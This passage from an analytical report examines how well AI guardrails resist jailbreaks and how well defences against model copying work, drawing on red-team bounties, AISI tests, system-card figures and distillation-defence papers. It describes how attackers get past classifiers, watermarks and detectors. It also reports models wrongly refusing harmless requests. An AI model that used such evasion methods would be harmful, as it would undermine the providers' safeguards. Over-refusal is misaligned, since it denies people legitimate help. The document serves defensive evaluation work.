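To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can afford many false positives because its flags lead only to a second check. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs *c*, the small one costs about a third of that, so the cascade costs about

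*c*/3 + 0.1*c* = 0.43*c*.

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this total, so the production version replaces it with a probe. The probe needs almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to around 0.055*c*, an eighth of what the cascade needs. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

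Training the probe was harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text, and only one may turn harmful later. If every token counted equally, the shared opening would appear under both labels and the probe would learn to score it at about 50%. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the error at each position *t* a weight of

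*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and τ was set to 1. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm costs it a great deal. That is appropriate for a live service, where a single flag can end an answer. The averaging also stops one odd token from causing a flag.

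When the probe sends an exchange to the larger classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a combination of this kind let through fewer attacks than either part alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas two separate classifiers agreed more closely. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

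Red-teamers tested all four designs with sets of eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the unguarded model's score.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
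| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute that the researchers report is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. They measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 through a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without affecting the answers. The rate includes any correctly flagged misuse, though the base-rate example suggests that most flags may still fall on legitimate users.

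Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers. Four were universal jailbreaks, which got the model to answer all eight questions at the half-detail standard. The red-teamers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

For the production version, "no universal jailbreak" meant only that, in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, no single attack drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must therefore have drawn such answers to six or seven. A footnote in the same paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, so by that description the red-teamers may have found one.

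One vulnerability is also too few to rank the designs. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the older pair's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. The results are good evidence that the production version uses much less compute and weaker evidence that it is harder to break.

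### When no attack succeeds

If *n* people independently attack a guardrail and all fail, we can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that fewer than about 3/*n* of similar people would succeed. For the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty, this limit is 1.6%. If 1,000 similar people made the same effort, as many as 16 might find a universal jailbreak, and any of them could publish it.

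The limit does not cover people with different skills, tools or motives. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question in full detail. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

Payment affects how hard people try. The first bounty paid for an answer once it reached half the helpful-only model's score, so participants had little reason to improve it further. A government or criminal group might value a working jailbreak at far more than $15,000 and spend months on it. But the bounty also made attacks easier than they would be in practice, because it told participants which answers had passed. A real attacker without scientific training might be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

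The result also depends on which fixed questions the provider chooses. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A provider that chose ten questions like the hardest one would have reported a much stronger guardrail. All the questions concerned CBRN weapons, so the results do not apply to fraud or hacking. Participants attacked a chatbot, and a model that runs programs or searches the web may have other weaknesses.

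Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the questions, built the grader and published the results. Its grader probably made the classifiers look worse in some cases, because participants could score points with very long answers or with questions so reworded that the answers were little use. The grader may also have missed harmful answers that did not contain the expected facts. Anthropic published unflattering findings, including the 44% refusal rate and the experts' success against the cascade. But it withheld some details of the classifiers for security reasons, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

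A failed attack is still informative if the tester reports who tried, for how long and with what access. It can show that well-known tricks no longer work and that attackers of a given skill need more than a given amount of time. In the first bounty, for example, none of the successful reports used the established universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. However many attacks fail, a jailbreak may still exist. OpenAI accepts that any model of this type is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and it tries to ensure that finding them takes considerable time and effort.

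### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sells no models, which makes it a more independent judge, although it relies on voluntary collaborations with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports how long its experts take to break a model's guardrails. According to Computer Weekly, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, gives an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, about the same ratio.

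The improvement was uneven. Davies explained that the red team needed about 5 hours to get answers from one model in a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, with capability explaining only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He credited the gains to companies' investment in guardrails, such as separate classifiers and extra training. His team had still broken every system it had tested.

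More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The difference from the earlier seven hours doesn't show that guardrails weakened, because resistance varies so much from one subject to another. Attackers may also gain experience and better tools, in which case a guardrail has to improve just to keep the time constant.

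Automation makes hours of expert work a less useful measure of safeguards. The Star described a case in which the team's program sent thousands of questions and prompts to an unnamed AI system until the system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face, have defeated most published defences.

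An attacker who automates the search may need only a few hours of skilled work, followed by a great many queries. The provider might notice thousands of strange requests and close the account. A test that lets the red team continue after every flag does not measure this protection. If a test reports only hours, readers cannot tell how many requests the provider had a chance to notice.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

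Jailbreak figures in a system card often measure a single guardrail. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI tested the model's refusals without the classifiers that protect the public service. It ran the same test on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper alternatives to Astra. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models and recorded how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

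| Subject of the jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Computer security | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates Astra's improvement because the attacker models were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores. New attacks designed for Astra would probably succeed more often than this fixed set did. As a precaution, OpenAI had an attacker model that it had not used in training write half the prompts, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

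OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites the rise from 59% to 91.5% in computer security as evidence of stronger guardrails. The remaining 8.5% would be a serious weakness if refusals were the only defence. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI recognises this problem and also tests the model against attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

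In OpenAI's other biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use requests, compared with 91.1%. Legitimate users were slightly worse off, because wrongful refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar pattern but weaker results. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests are dangerous, which would explain part of the gap between their results. Outside tests are useful because a provider that writes both the policy and the test cannot discover that its policy is too lax.

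OpenAI also had people and programs attack Astra with its classifiers switched on. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which were based on both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. These testers had more information than ordinary users, including which guardrail had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacking software, and the company says it has since added mitigations. One measured part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the time spent running the target model.

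The internal search had access to Astra's hidden reasoning and to OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which may explain why it succeeded where the private organisations did not. The two groups may also have defined success differently. If OpenAI had reported only the outside tests, the guardrails would have seemed more effective to readers.

Later models can be easier to jailbreak. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He thought the adjustment had solved part of the problem. Providers cannot assume that a new model will be as resistant as the last, or that every existing guardrail will work on it unchanged. OpenAI, for example, has to retrain its activation probes for each model because the patterns they read differ.

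## Laboratory experiments on preventing and detecting copying

Testing a defence against copying takes longer than testing one against jailbreaks. A red-teamer can read an answer and see whether a jailbreak worked, but copying does harm only after someone has trained a student model on the answers. Researchers therefore act as both defender and copier. They collect answers from an open-weight teacher model with and without a defence, train a student on each set and compare the students.

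A provider can act against copying at four stages. It can look for suspicious patterns in the queries, alter the answers so that a student model learns less from them, hide a mark in the answers for the student to inherit, or test whether a finished model derives from the teacher. Altered answers may prevent copying without revealing who attempted it. Marks and tests of descent provide evidence only after the copy exists. Detecting suspicious queries can stop a copier early, but only if the provider acts on the warning.

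*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of ten defences across all four stages. Earlier results were hard to compare because teams had mostly tested their own defences on models and questions they chose themselves. Liu and colleagues gave each of six copying methods the same number of queries, usually 1,000. They compared the copying methods using a Llama teacher with 70 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, and the defences using a Qwen teacher with 72 billion and a student with 7 billion.

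### What students learned without a defence

The simplest copying method, SeqKD, sends ready-made questions to the teacher and trains the student directly on the answers. SODA adds a second round, in which the student learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. QEDKS starts from three questions and builds the rest from templates and from follow-ups to the teacher's answers. Of the other three methods, Model Leeching keeps only the part of each answer that solves the task, while LoRD and GAD use more elaborate training.

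Without any defence, the SeqKD, SODA and Model Leeching students all averaged about 61% on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. The QEDKS student averaged 59%, LoRD 57% and GAD 56%, so elaborate training did not help. Liu and colleagues also measured fidelity, how closely a student's answers resemble the teacher's, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than unrelated texts. Model Leeching scored 0.07, compared with 0.34 for SeqKD. A student can therefore match another in ability while writing much less like the teacher, which makes it harder to recognise copies by their writing.

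The number of queries had surprisingly little effect on the SeqKD student's score, which was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. After 10,000 queries, its answers had become very repetitive, a fault that a real copier would notice and try to fix. The student probably had most of its ability before the experiment, but the result tables do not include its score before training.

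The training was also light. With 1,000 answers processed in groups of 32, the SeqKD student's parameters were updated only about 31 times. The QEDKS student had about 125 updates, at ten times the learning rate. In the Qwen pair, the SeqKD student ended with a fidelity of −0.02, so its answers were no closer to the teacher's than unrelated text. Neither a defence nor a mark can be tested properly on a student that has barely learned from its teacher, so the QEDKS results are more informative than those for SeqKD and SODA.

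### Spotting copiers by their queries

Each of a copier's queries may look ordinary on its own, so a detector has to examine many together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares a batch of new queries with ordinary past traffic using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Two of its authors also worked on the benchmark.

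The detector first uses an embedding model to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar lists. It then measures the similarity of two queries *x* and *y* as

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The value of σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the detector averages the results for four values. For *m* ordinary queries *x* and *n* new queries *y*,

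MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity among the ordinary queries, the second is the average among the new queries, and the last is twice the average between the two groups. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.30. If the new queries are ordinary too, all three averages are about 0.30 and the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. A copier who keeps asking about one subject might produce averages of 0.50 among the new queries and 0.28 between the groups, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.56 = 0.24.

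The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing many pairs of ordinary batches and choosing the value that only 5% of the pairs exceed. This requires no examples of copying, so the detector can in principle catch methods that nobody has seen before.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested a detector on 14 combinations of copying queries and normal traffic, in batches of 1,500 queries. The detector flagged every batch that came entirely from a copier and only 0.3% of ordinary batches. It flagged 93.7% of batches when copying queries made up 10% of the batch, and 59% when they made up 5%. The detector needed large batches to find diluted traffic. On five of the combinations, with a 10% share of copying queries, it caught 93.6% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of batches of 100.

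The researchers also simulated a copier who chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to as low as 70%, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. This suggests that evading detection makes copying less effective, although the test covered only one simple task, judging whether film reviews were positive.

The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When copiers' queries made up 5% of the records, the detector flagged 63% of honest batches and almost none of the batches in which 5% of queries came from copiers. A provider that copiers have been using for months may not have clean records.

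In the benchmark, the same detector flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries and none of the 20 SeqKD batches. The source of the questions is a more likely explanation than the size of the batches. SeqKD drew about 80% of its questions from real conversations with chatbots, whereas QEDKS built its questions from templates. The benchmark's batches held only 50 queries, which may have made detection harder, but batches of 100 were enough to catch nearly all undiluted copying in the earlier study. Of two older detectors, SEAT flagged all the QEDKS batches but only one SeqKD batch, and PRADA flagged one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches.

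Neither study shows how often the detector would flag honest customers. The benchmark used only four honest batches, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The 0.3% in the earlier study comes from far more data, but its honest batches were queries drawn at random from a pool, whereas real customers specialise. A law firm that sends 1,500 contracts to be summarised would look very different from average traffic, and the detector measures only that difference, not the firm's purpose.

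### Answers that teach less

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025, changes how the teacher chooses each token. Normally the teacher picks token *x* according to its probability *p*(*x*). With the defence, the chance of picking *x* is proportional to

exp[log *p*(*x*) / τ + λΔ(*x*)],

where τ controls how random the choice is, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Δ(*x*) estimates how much worse a student would become by learning to write *x*. If λ is 0, the teacher answers as usual.

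To estimate Δ, the provider keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in for the copier's student. It works out which change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at a task such as maths, and makes a tiny change of size ε in that direction. If *q*(*x*) is the stand-in's probability for *x* before the change and *q*′(*x*) is its probability afterwards, then

Δ(*x*) = [log *q*′(*x*) − log *q*(*x*)] / ε.

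The answer is therefore more likely to include tokens to which the damaged stand-in gives a higher probability than the original does. The method relies on the copier's real student learning in much the same way as the stand-in.

Honest users also receive the altered answers, and the loss of accuracy can be large. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff on school maths problems in which the teacher loses about 20% of its accuracy and the student loses about 40%.

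Even this result assumes a copier that asks each question once and trains on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues propose that every test should specify how many queries the copier can send, how many distinct questions it has, and which features of the provider's interface it can use. They found that cleaning up the collected answers before training significantly raised the student's accuracy, and this requires no further queries and no knowledge of the defence. They also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found such defences much weaker against students that give more weight to the most useful answers.

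The benchmark included two other methods of this kind. DOGe retrains part of the teacher so that its answers are still useful to people but mislead a student. In trace rewriting, a model rewrites each complete answer before the provider releases it. The table gives the students' average accuracy.

| Copying method | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
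| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

The only sizeable effect was from antidistillation sampling, which lowered QEDKS's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and its fidelity from 0.14 to −0.07. Trace rewriting was the only defence that lowered accuracy for all three methods, by less than one point each. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance. They also did not measure how much worse the altered answers would be for honest users.

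In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) did measure how much accuracy honest users lose, but for simpler ways of altering answers. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The last column of the table shows the accuracy honest users would get from the defended teacher, calculated from Jiang's figures for that loss.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, coding | Defended teacher, maths |
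|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts lowered maths scores by about 18 points for honest users but only 1.2 for the student. Paraphrasing also failed, which Jiang suggests is because an answer that remains correct and keeps the same information is still good training material. Like the benchmark, his results do not include the student's score before training. If it was already close to 67.8%, most of these defences had very little improvement to prevent.

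Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly hurt the student, and only in maths. But the teacher's accuracy also fell to 12.6%, which should not have happened, because deleting steps that a model has already written does not change its final answer. Jiang's procedure probably lost or altered many of the answers too. The student may have done badly because it learned from wrong answers rather than because it saw no reasoning. OpenAI's student study, covered in the next section, tests the effect of hiding reasoning more directly.

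Newer proposals try to reduce the harm to honest users. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the answers, on the theory that student models gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating style, but acknowledges that altering text may make it less natural. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) gives authorised users the original reasoning and everyone else an edited version, so it spares honest users only if the provider can identify them. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company was already inserting fake tool definitions into some sessions to hinder copying, but they give no figures on how well this works.

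### Targeting copiers with many accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes the random numbers the teacher model uses to choose its answers but leaves its probabilities alone. A model normally uses fresh random numbers for every answer. Under this scheme, the provider groups queries by meaning and derives the random numbers from the group and from how many queries in that group the account has already sent. One account's third question about quadratic equations therefore uses the same random numbers as another account's third. For any single account, each possible answer keeps its usual probability, but a copier who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets 50 similar answers.

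In the simplest version, which ignores prompts, *K* accounts that collect *T* answers each get only *T* different answers in total. A standard upper bound on the student's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* instead of 1/√(*KT*). If 50 accounts collect 20,000 answers each, only 20,000 of the million answers are different, and the bound is about seven times as large as it would be if they were all different. When users write their own prompts, the copier's loss depends on how many groups its questions fall into, and a copier with broad interests loses less.

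Diao and colleagues report each student's score before training, so the share of the gain that the defence removed is easy to calculate.

| Test and student | Before training | Normal answers | Shared random numbers | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| School maths (GSM8K), DeepSeek | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Competition maths (MATH), Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
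| Competition maths (MATH), DeepSeek | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Coding (HumanEval), Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

This is better evidence of prevention than the other experiments, but the students still kept 56% to 81% of their gains. The experiment also favoured the defence because the copier asked ten versions of every question. A copier who asked each question once would have far fewer similar answers to lose. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier who worked out how the provider groups queries could adapt, but they did not test the scheme against such a copier.

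The defence weakened considerably when the grouping was imperfect. In a test with image generators, Diao and colleagues measured the distance between the student's images and real ones, with a lower distance meaning better images. With perfect grouping and fully shared randomness, the defence raised the distance from 8.5 to 29.8. When the provider assigned 70% of queries to the right group and shared 70% of the randomness, the distance rose only to 9.2.

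The word "lossless" in the title applies to a person with one account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a research group running large tests from many accounts would get less varied answers, and they suggest that providers offer such groups another route. Two pupils who each began by asking for the same essay in the same words could also receive identical essays, which neither would notice alone.

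Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, instead give worse answers only to accounts that a detector has already flagged, much as the US agencies advise. Their method is for services that return a score for each possible answer, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. It adds random noise to every score *z*:

*z*′ = *z* + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ².

The provider sets σ in proportion to the typical gap between the two highest scores. With two options and σ equal to the gap between them, the noise puts the lower-scoring one first 24% of the time. Scaling the noise to the gap lets the provider choose how much accuracy to remove. For eight language models, the result was within 1.4% of the target on average.

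In one test, the defence's strongest setting cut a Qwen teacher's accuracy from 72% to 53.1%. One student started at 64.2% and ended at 62.9%, compared with 67.8% without the defence. A second student also gained nothing, while the smallest kept about a third of its gain. A copier can weaken the defence by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the scores, since *M* repeats reduce the variance of the noise to σ²/*M*. In an experiment with image classifiers, 16 repeats restored nearly all of the student's accuracy. Reusing the same noise for identical inputs prevented this, though Wang and colleagues accept that slightly different inputs would still get fresh noise.

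Only the accounts that the provider flags get worse answers. At the strongest setting, a wrongly flagged customer would get about a quarter fewer correct answers. Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag accounts more readily when the penalty is milder than a ban. But banned customers at least know that something has happened and can appeal. The experiments also do not cover written answers, which most copiers of chatbots collect.

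### Marks that a student should inherit

The benchmark tested three kinds of provenance mark. One of them, Radioactivity, is a watermark with a secret key. Before the teacher writes each token, the key and the preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the teacher becomes more likely to use tokens from that quarter. A student trained on the teacher's answers may pick up the same preference. To test a suspect model, the provider has it generate text and counts the tokens that come from the selected quarters. If the model is unmarked, 1,000 tokens should include about 250 of these, with a standard deviation of about 14. The probability of getting 300 or more by chance, called the p-value, is about 0.0001.

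Diao and colleagues report that this method's inventors could detect the mark even when only a small fraction of a student model's training text carried it, but the benchmark's p-values are much less encouraging.

| Copying method | Student trained on unmarked answers | Student trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SODA | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| QEDKS | 0.00000003 | 0.00000003 |

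The test found no convincing mark in the SeqKD and SODA students. With QEDKS, the students trained on marked and unmarked answers had practically the same p-value, which was low enough to look like overwhelming proof of a mark. Something other than the mark caused both results. The questions in QEDKS are closely related, and a student that keeps repeating the same phrases might break the test's assumption that each token is a separate piece of evidence. A provider that relied on this p-value could accuse a developer whose model was never trained on marked answers. Anyone who offers such a test as proof should first run it on many unmarked models.

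Antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP), like antidistillation sampling, uses a stand-in student, but uses it to choose marks that a real student is likely to learn. It left no detectable signal in the SeqKD and SODA students, and the p-value of about 0.88 for the QEDKS student is no evidence of a mark either. GINSEW, which adds a secret wave pattern to the teacher's probabilities, did no better, with signal-to-noise scores all below 10⁻¹⁹. In the SODA student, the score was lower with the mark than without it.

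None of the three marks noticeably reduced the students' ability, so they would not have prevented copying. The failure to detect them may be partly due to the experiment's small size. Radioactivity picks a new part of the vocabulary for each short sequence of tokens, and a student trained on only 1,000 answers has few chances to learn what follows any particular sequence. The mark might be easier to detect after a campaign that collected millions of answers.

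### Rewriting the answers before training

The watermark-removal theorem discussed earlier concerns someone trying to erase a mark from a text. Liu and colleagues tested two practical ways of doing this on answers with provenance marks. They used either a paraphrasing model to reword each answer or a translation model to turn it into French and back into English. They then trained new SeqKD students in the Llama pair, and these students' accuracy was as follows.

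| Mark in the answers | Not rewritten | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity | 58.1% | 56.1% | 48.6% |
| ADFP | 60.3% | 56.7% | 48.9% |
| GINSEW | 56.3% | 56.2% | 51.1% |

Fidelity fell by more than half after paraphrasing and by at least three-quarters after translation. The Radioactivity p-value rose from 0.31 to 0.53 with paraphrasing and 0.80 with translation, but even 0.31 was not evidence of a mark. Before rewriting, the students trained on ADFP and GINSEW answers had shown no more sign of a mark than an unmarked student, so there was no detectable mark to remove. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether copiers can escape detection.

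Rewriting a teacher's answers badly can weaken the copier's model, but better rewriting may do much less harm. In *DistillGuard*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters paraphrased the teacher's answers as a defence, and the students' maths scores stayed between 63% and 69%, compared with 68% without paraphrasing. A copier could use the same kind of model to disguise marked answers, and the student's performance might fall very little.

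### Checking a finished model

A descent test doesn't change the teacher's answers, so it doesn't affect honest users. DuFFin asks the teacher and a suspect model the same questions and compares their answers. The benchmark's version used 508 multiple-choice questions and counted how often the two models chose the same option.

| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers in the experiment? | Agreement with the teacher |
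|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS student | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the students' starting point | No | 27.8% |
| SODA student | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD student | Yes | 25.2% |

If the test worked, the three students would score highest. But the students outscored the other four models in only two of the 12 possible pairings, when chance alone would average six. The most likely reason is that agreement partly measures ability. Two good models often choose the same option because it is correct.

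The SeqKD and SODA students ended up very close to their starting point, which again suggests that they learned little from the teacher. QEDKS raised agreement from 27.8% to 46.7%, which a provider could notice if it knew which open-weight model the copier had started with. This change would still not prove copying, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own further-trained version of the same starting model, agreed with the teacher far more often than any student did. That model also comes from the teacher's model family and may share some of its training data, so it is a hard case for the test. A provider accusing a rival could easily face the same difficulty, since separate developers may train on much of the same public text.

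### From the laboratory to a live service

All these experiments are small compared with commercial copying.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, defences | Qwen, 72 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | 1,000 |
| Jiang | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 10,000 |
| Libon and colleagues | DeepSeek distillation of a Qwen model, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion | 5,231 |
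| Wang and colleagues, language models | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 0.5 to 3 billion | 12,042 |

Diao and colleagues used a much larger teacher, with 397 billion parameters, but their students were also small. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of copying campaigns that involved more than 16 million exchanges, 1,600 times as many as the benchmark's largest test. With more traffic, a provider has more queries to examine and more chances for a mark to pass to the student. But a copier with millions of answers can also discard the suspicious ones and still have enough to train on. The experiments are too small to show which effect would be stronger.

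A student model could also gain more from a frontier model than from most of the teachers in these experiments. Jiang's student was already a capable assistant from the same family as its teacher, so it had less to gain than a rival developer's model might from the best system on the market. A defence that removed a third of a large gain would be worth having, even if it looked useless in an experiment where the student hardly improved.

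None of the experiments included a reseller. The MMD detector did well on batches that came entirely from a copier, but a proxy network can mix a copier's queries with those of thousands of ordinary customers. Tests in which only 5% of each batch came from a copier imitate part of this problem, and the detector missed about four in ten of those batches, even with 1,500 queries in each. The method of shared random numbers is designed to catch copiers who use many accounts, but Diao and colleagues tested it on simulated accounts, without a reseller's other customers.

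The experiments also tested the defences only against students that learned from the teacher's answers or scores. A copier could instead have the teacher write programming problems and tests to check the solutions. The student would then train by reinforcement learning, attempting each problem many times and adjusting its parameters to favour solutions that passed the tests. Because it would learn from its own solutions, it would be unlikely to pick up a mark in the teacher's wording, and altered explanations would do it little harm. The provider could still spoil the problems or the tests, but honest programmers who asked for the same material would get spoiled versions too.

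## Measured effects of protecting hidden reasoning

Most of the laboratory defences that altered a teacher model's answers did little to limit what student models learned, and Jiang's test of removing the reasoning was too flawed to show whether that works better. OpenAI and Anthropic have still made hiding their models' reasoning central to their defences against copying. In October and November 2026, they published figures on how well they now keep that reasoning from copiers.

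### Why copiers want the reasoning

A student model that sees only a teacher model's final answers often gets little information about how to work them out. Suppose the teacher answers 17 × 24 with "408". The student trains by predicting the teacher's text one token at a time, so it has to learn to go straight from the question to the answer, and it may just memorise the answer. If the text also includes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easier to predict and the method works for other numbers.

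On harder tasks, the answer leaves out much of the model's reasoning. A repaired program may differ from the faulty one by three lines, while the model's written reasoning, or trace, may run to several pages. The trace can include the causes the model considered, the tests it ran and why it revised its conclusions. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that traces show how a model breaks down a problem, uses a tool or corrects a mistake. Anthropic considers traces the most valuable data for someone copying a model, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of copying.

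### Summaries and encrypted blocks

The summaries that providers show users outline what the model did but leave out the exact wording and most of the steps.

While fixing a fault in a program, a model may reason for a while and then have the customer's software run a test. When the result comes back, the model needs its earlier reasoning to carry on sensibly, and a summary is not enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer's software, which cannot read it. The software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each request, so OpenAI does not have to store a copy between requests.

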